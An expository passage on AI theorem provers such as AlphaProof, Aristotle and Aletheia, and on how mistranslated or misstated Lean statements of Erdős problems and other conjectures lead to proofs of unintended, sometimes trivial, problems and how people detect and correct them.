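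*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write such proofs. It receives a reward of −1 for each tactic. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, so the example has a starting value of −3 even though the proof uses four tactics. This encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates the value of each state, and a tree search uses both. The search converts an estimate of T remaining steps into a score of γ^(T−1), the same formula as for the values in Murphy's corridor.

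The value therefore estimates the distance to a proof of the statement as written. Like DeepCubeAg's check of a puzzle's end state, the kernel's check can't detect a mistake in the definition of success.

### Eighty million statements, faithful or not

People had written far too few problems in Lean to train AlphaProof, so Hubert and colleagues trained a language model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. They kept several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the model improved, which turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

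Experts judged the translations correct for 60% of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Each problem had one carefully selected translation, so these results don't measure what share of the 80 million statements were faithful.

A translator that uses Lean's natural numbers where the source meant integers can turn a true statement into a false one. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 5 is 0. The rule a − b + b = a then fails, because 2 − 5 + 5 is 5 rather than 2.

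AlphaProof could train without anyone finding these errors. For each attempt, the program chose at random whether the prover should try to prove or disprove the statement, and either a proof or a disproof supplied training data. The program never retried a disproved statement, and it gave low priority to statements that the prover had proved several times in a row or had repeatedly failed to settle.

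Hubert and colleagues argue that every translation is useful practice "regardless of its fidelity", because it is still a valid formal problem. The network learns from pairs of a proof state and a tactic that worked there. What a tactic does depends on the proof state, not on whether the original statement matched its source. Hindsight relabeling works for the same reason, since changing a robot's goal doesn't change what its actions did.

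AlphaProof's success rate on problems that experts had translated by hand rose throughout training, which shows that the mixture of statements was useful as a whole, but there was no comparison with training on faithful translations alone. A second experiment gives more direct evidence that unwanted statements can help. For each hard problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, and AlphaProof trained on them before trying the original again. This raised its success rate on past Olympiad problems from 43.7% to 58.3%. But the variants were deliberately similar to the target, and this training used far more computation than the search it was compared with.

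Disproofs can also show that a goal is impossible, which a success rate of zero can't do. Some problems at the 2024 Olympiad asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof tried to disprove each candidate in a search of up to ten minutes. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to a third. Failure to find a disproof is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true. Statements that AlphaProof neither proves nor disproves also don't affect the learned values, because the program discards failed attempts.

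Experts wrote the formal statements for the competition by hand. While a mistranslation in training could waste some practice, one in the competition could have given AlphaProof credit for a problem it had not solved.

### Intermediate results as new goals

Failed proof attempts can also supply training data. Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021), in *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*, used a prover that negates the conjecture and combines the negation with the axioms until it reaches a contradiction. A network scores each intermediate result by how likely it is to be part of a proof.

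In an example from their appendix, the axioms are that Alice is Bob's parent, that Bob is Charlie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The prover has to show that Alice is somebody's grandparent:

1. It assumes that Alice has no grandchildren.
2. It follows that no child of Alice has children.
3. It follows that Bob has no children.
4. This contradicts the axiom that Bob is Charlie's parent, so the assumption was false.

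Suppose the search runs out of time after step 3. The program can relabel the attempt as a successful derivation of "Bob has no children" and mark the results that led to it as useful. Unlike the labels for web agents, this label doesn't need a judge to confirm it, because the program derived the result by valid steps.

The new goal contradicts the axioms and follows only because the prover assumed something false. Deriving it is still good practice because the full proof needs the same steps. An attempt can produce thousands of other intermediate results, which may not help with the proof. The program favours short ones because the contradiction it is looking for has length zero, but length is only a rough guide to whether a result is worth deriving.

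Aygün and colleagues tested the method on 1,116 conjectures from a standard library. Only proofs of the original conjectures counted as successes.

| Prover | Conjectures proved |
|---|---|
| Basic prover without learning | 490 |
| Learning from completed proofs only | 753 |
| Learning with relabeling | 949 |
| E, a hand-designed prover, after one hour | 935 |
| E, after up to seven days | 972 |

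Relabeling helped most where early proofs were scarce. In one group of 143 conjectures, the basic prover proved 6, learning from completed proofs raised this to 8, and relabeling raised it to 86.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a system that invents its own conjectures as well as proving them. It uses relabeled results to train both the prover and the part that proposes conjectures. Relabeling was crucial for the system to keep proposing harder statements that it could prove. But a hard theorem can be of no interest to anyone, and how to give AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting is an open research question, according to Hubert and colleagues.

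### Proofs of the wrong statement

A misstated theorem matters more when someone wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match their intended meaning:

| Fault | Number corrected |
|---|---|
| The translation left out a condition or otherwise changed the meaning | 140 |
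| The translator overlooked how Lean represents something | 103 |
| The source left out something that experts take for granted | 23 |
| The statement changed as later texts repeated it | 15 |
| Lean grouped the symbols differently from what the translator expected | 9 |
| The source itself was mathematically wrong | 1 |

About 87% of these faults arose in translation. In one case, a definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. Lean treats every polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, all zero beyond the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

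The meaning of a question can depend on the answer supplied. In Lean, 1/2 × 2 is 1 with fractions but 0 in whole-number arithmetic, where 1/2 is rounded down to 0. Lean normally decides which kind of number to use after reading both sides of an equation, so a prover asked to fill in the result could have written either answer. The collection now fixes the kind of number in advance.

The maintainers regularly run AI provers on the collection and inspect the results by hand, and they mainly find misstatements. Many of the problems come from Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician whose questions Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.

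Erdős Problem 918 is about colouring infinite networks of points so that linked points have different colours. A draft Lean statement required a network in which every part with ℵ₁ points needs exactly ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the number of whole numbers and ℵ₁ is the next larger infinity. A 1968 paper by Erdős and a co-author has "at most ℵ₀", but a 1969 paper by Erdős omits "at most".

Without the words "at most", no such network can exist. If ℵ₁ points share only ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of the points. No two of those points are linked, so that part of the network needs only one colour. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, and people commenting on Bloom's website found one for a slightly different reading. The contributors then restored the missing words.

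Problem 124 attracted much more attention. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic, proved it in Lean. The problem takes a list of bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Aristotle proved that every whole number is then a sum with one term for each base, where each term uses only the digits 0 and 1 when written in its base. For example, if the list contains base 3 twice, 5 is 4 + 1, which is 11 + 1 in base 3.

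The Lean statement had an unintended extra condition, but the proof did not rely on it. A more serious problem was that Erdős himself had posed two versions, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two 1997 problem collections. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had omitted a key condition, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. According to Tao, nobody noticed this until the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

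*Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, shows that people worked out what had happened within hours. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to check the statement, and remarked that the proof was very short. Bloom then explained that there were two versions and that Aristotle had proved the easier one. Bloom had put the problem on the website without seriously trying to solve it.

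It is unclear which version Erdős intended in 1997. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder one and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. Bloom also noted weak evidence against this idea, since the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution and probably would have if its authors had known of it.

The short proof was a useful warning because its readers knew roughly how hard the problem should be. Lean would have accepted a thousand-page proof too. AlphaProof's value estimates could give a similar warning if they put a supposedly hard conjecture only a few steps from a proof, but somebody would have to compare the estimate with the expected difficulty. But a short proof doesn't by itself establish a fault. James Hanson, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that no theorem rules out a short proof of an important result.

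The source's wording of Problem 728 made the question trivial. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by a certain margin, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. A solver could set b equal to n, which makes the two products identical, and then make a as large as necessary. The corrected version also limits how far a + b may exceed n. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together proved a result about such a limited gap, and Sothanaphan (2026) explains the proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

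A misstated problem doesn't always have an easy proof. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language instead of Lean. It found a correct and non-trivial solution to Problem 75 as listed. The listing matched the paper by Erdős it was copied from, but outside experts recognised that Erdős's own wording was flawed. Neither the length of the proof nor a comparison with the source would have revealed the flaw.

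People could grade 200 of Aletheia's answers as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed the intended problem. The other 50 were valid solutions to different problems, mostly because nobody had told Aletheia how the website defined its technical terms.

### Which errors come to light

People found most of these faults by examining the result after a system settled the misstated problem. A misstated conjecture that stays unsolved looks like any other open problem, so the reported cases overrepresent faults that make a statement too easy to settle.

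An audit of 100 statements in the Formal Conjectures collection gives a less selective picture, because it also covered statements that no system had proved. The sample contained solved problems and simpler test statements instead of open conjectures. At least 14 of the 100 were unfaithful to their source:

- Seven had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard as intended.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
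- Three were weaker than intended, so a system could have received credit for proving too little.

Only the last three could have led to a false success. Reports of surprising AI proofs would probably miss most of the other 11.

Famous problems also have more readers. Buzzard and Bloom examined the proof of Problem 124 almost immediately, but there may be nobody who remembers what an obscure conjecture was supposed to mean. Feng and colleagues add that reports of AI progress often present only the successes and leave out the time people spend checking failures. They report progress on 13 of the 700 problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this isn't a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions already in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

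Joseph Myers, a participant in the discussion of Problem 124, proposed testing an AI system on the whole Formal Conjectures collection and reporting every success, failure and misstatement. This would show how often a proof reveals a faulty statement, though it would miss any faulty statements the system couldn't prove or disprove.

Reading every result afterward is becoming harder as provers improve. In *OEIS Open* (2026), AI models settled 147 of 492 machine-translated conjectures about number sequences, at $50 per conjecture. The paper estimates that the best models would settle about 216 at $200 per conjecture.

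People can instead check the statements before the provers start. For a benchmark of 68 conjectures by Erdős, Epoch AI took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures and had Bloom review each of the newly translated ones. A statement published in advance also can't have been written to fit a particular proof, as a relabeled goal is. The Lean version of the proof OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical adjustments.
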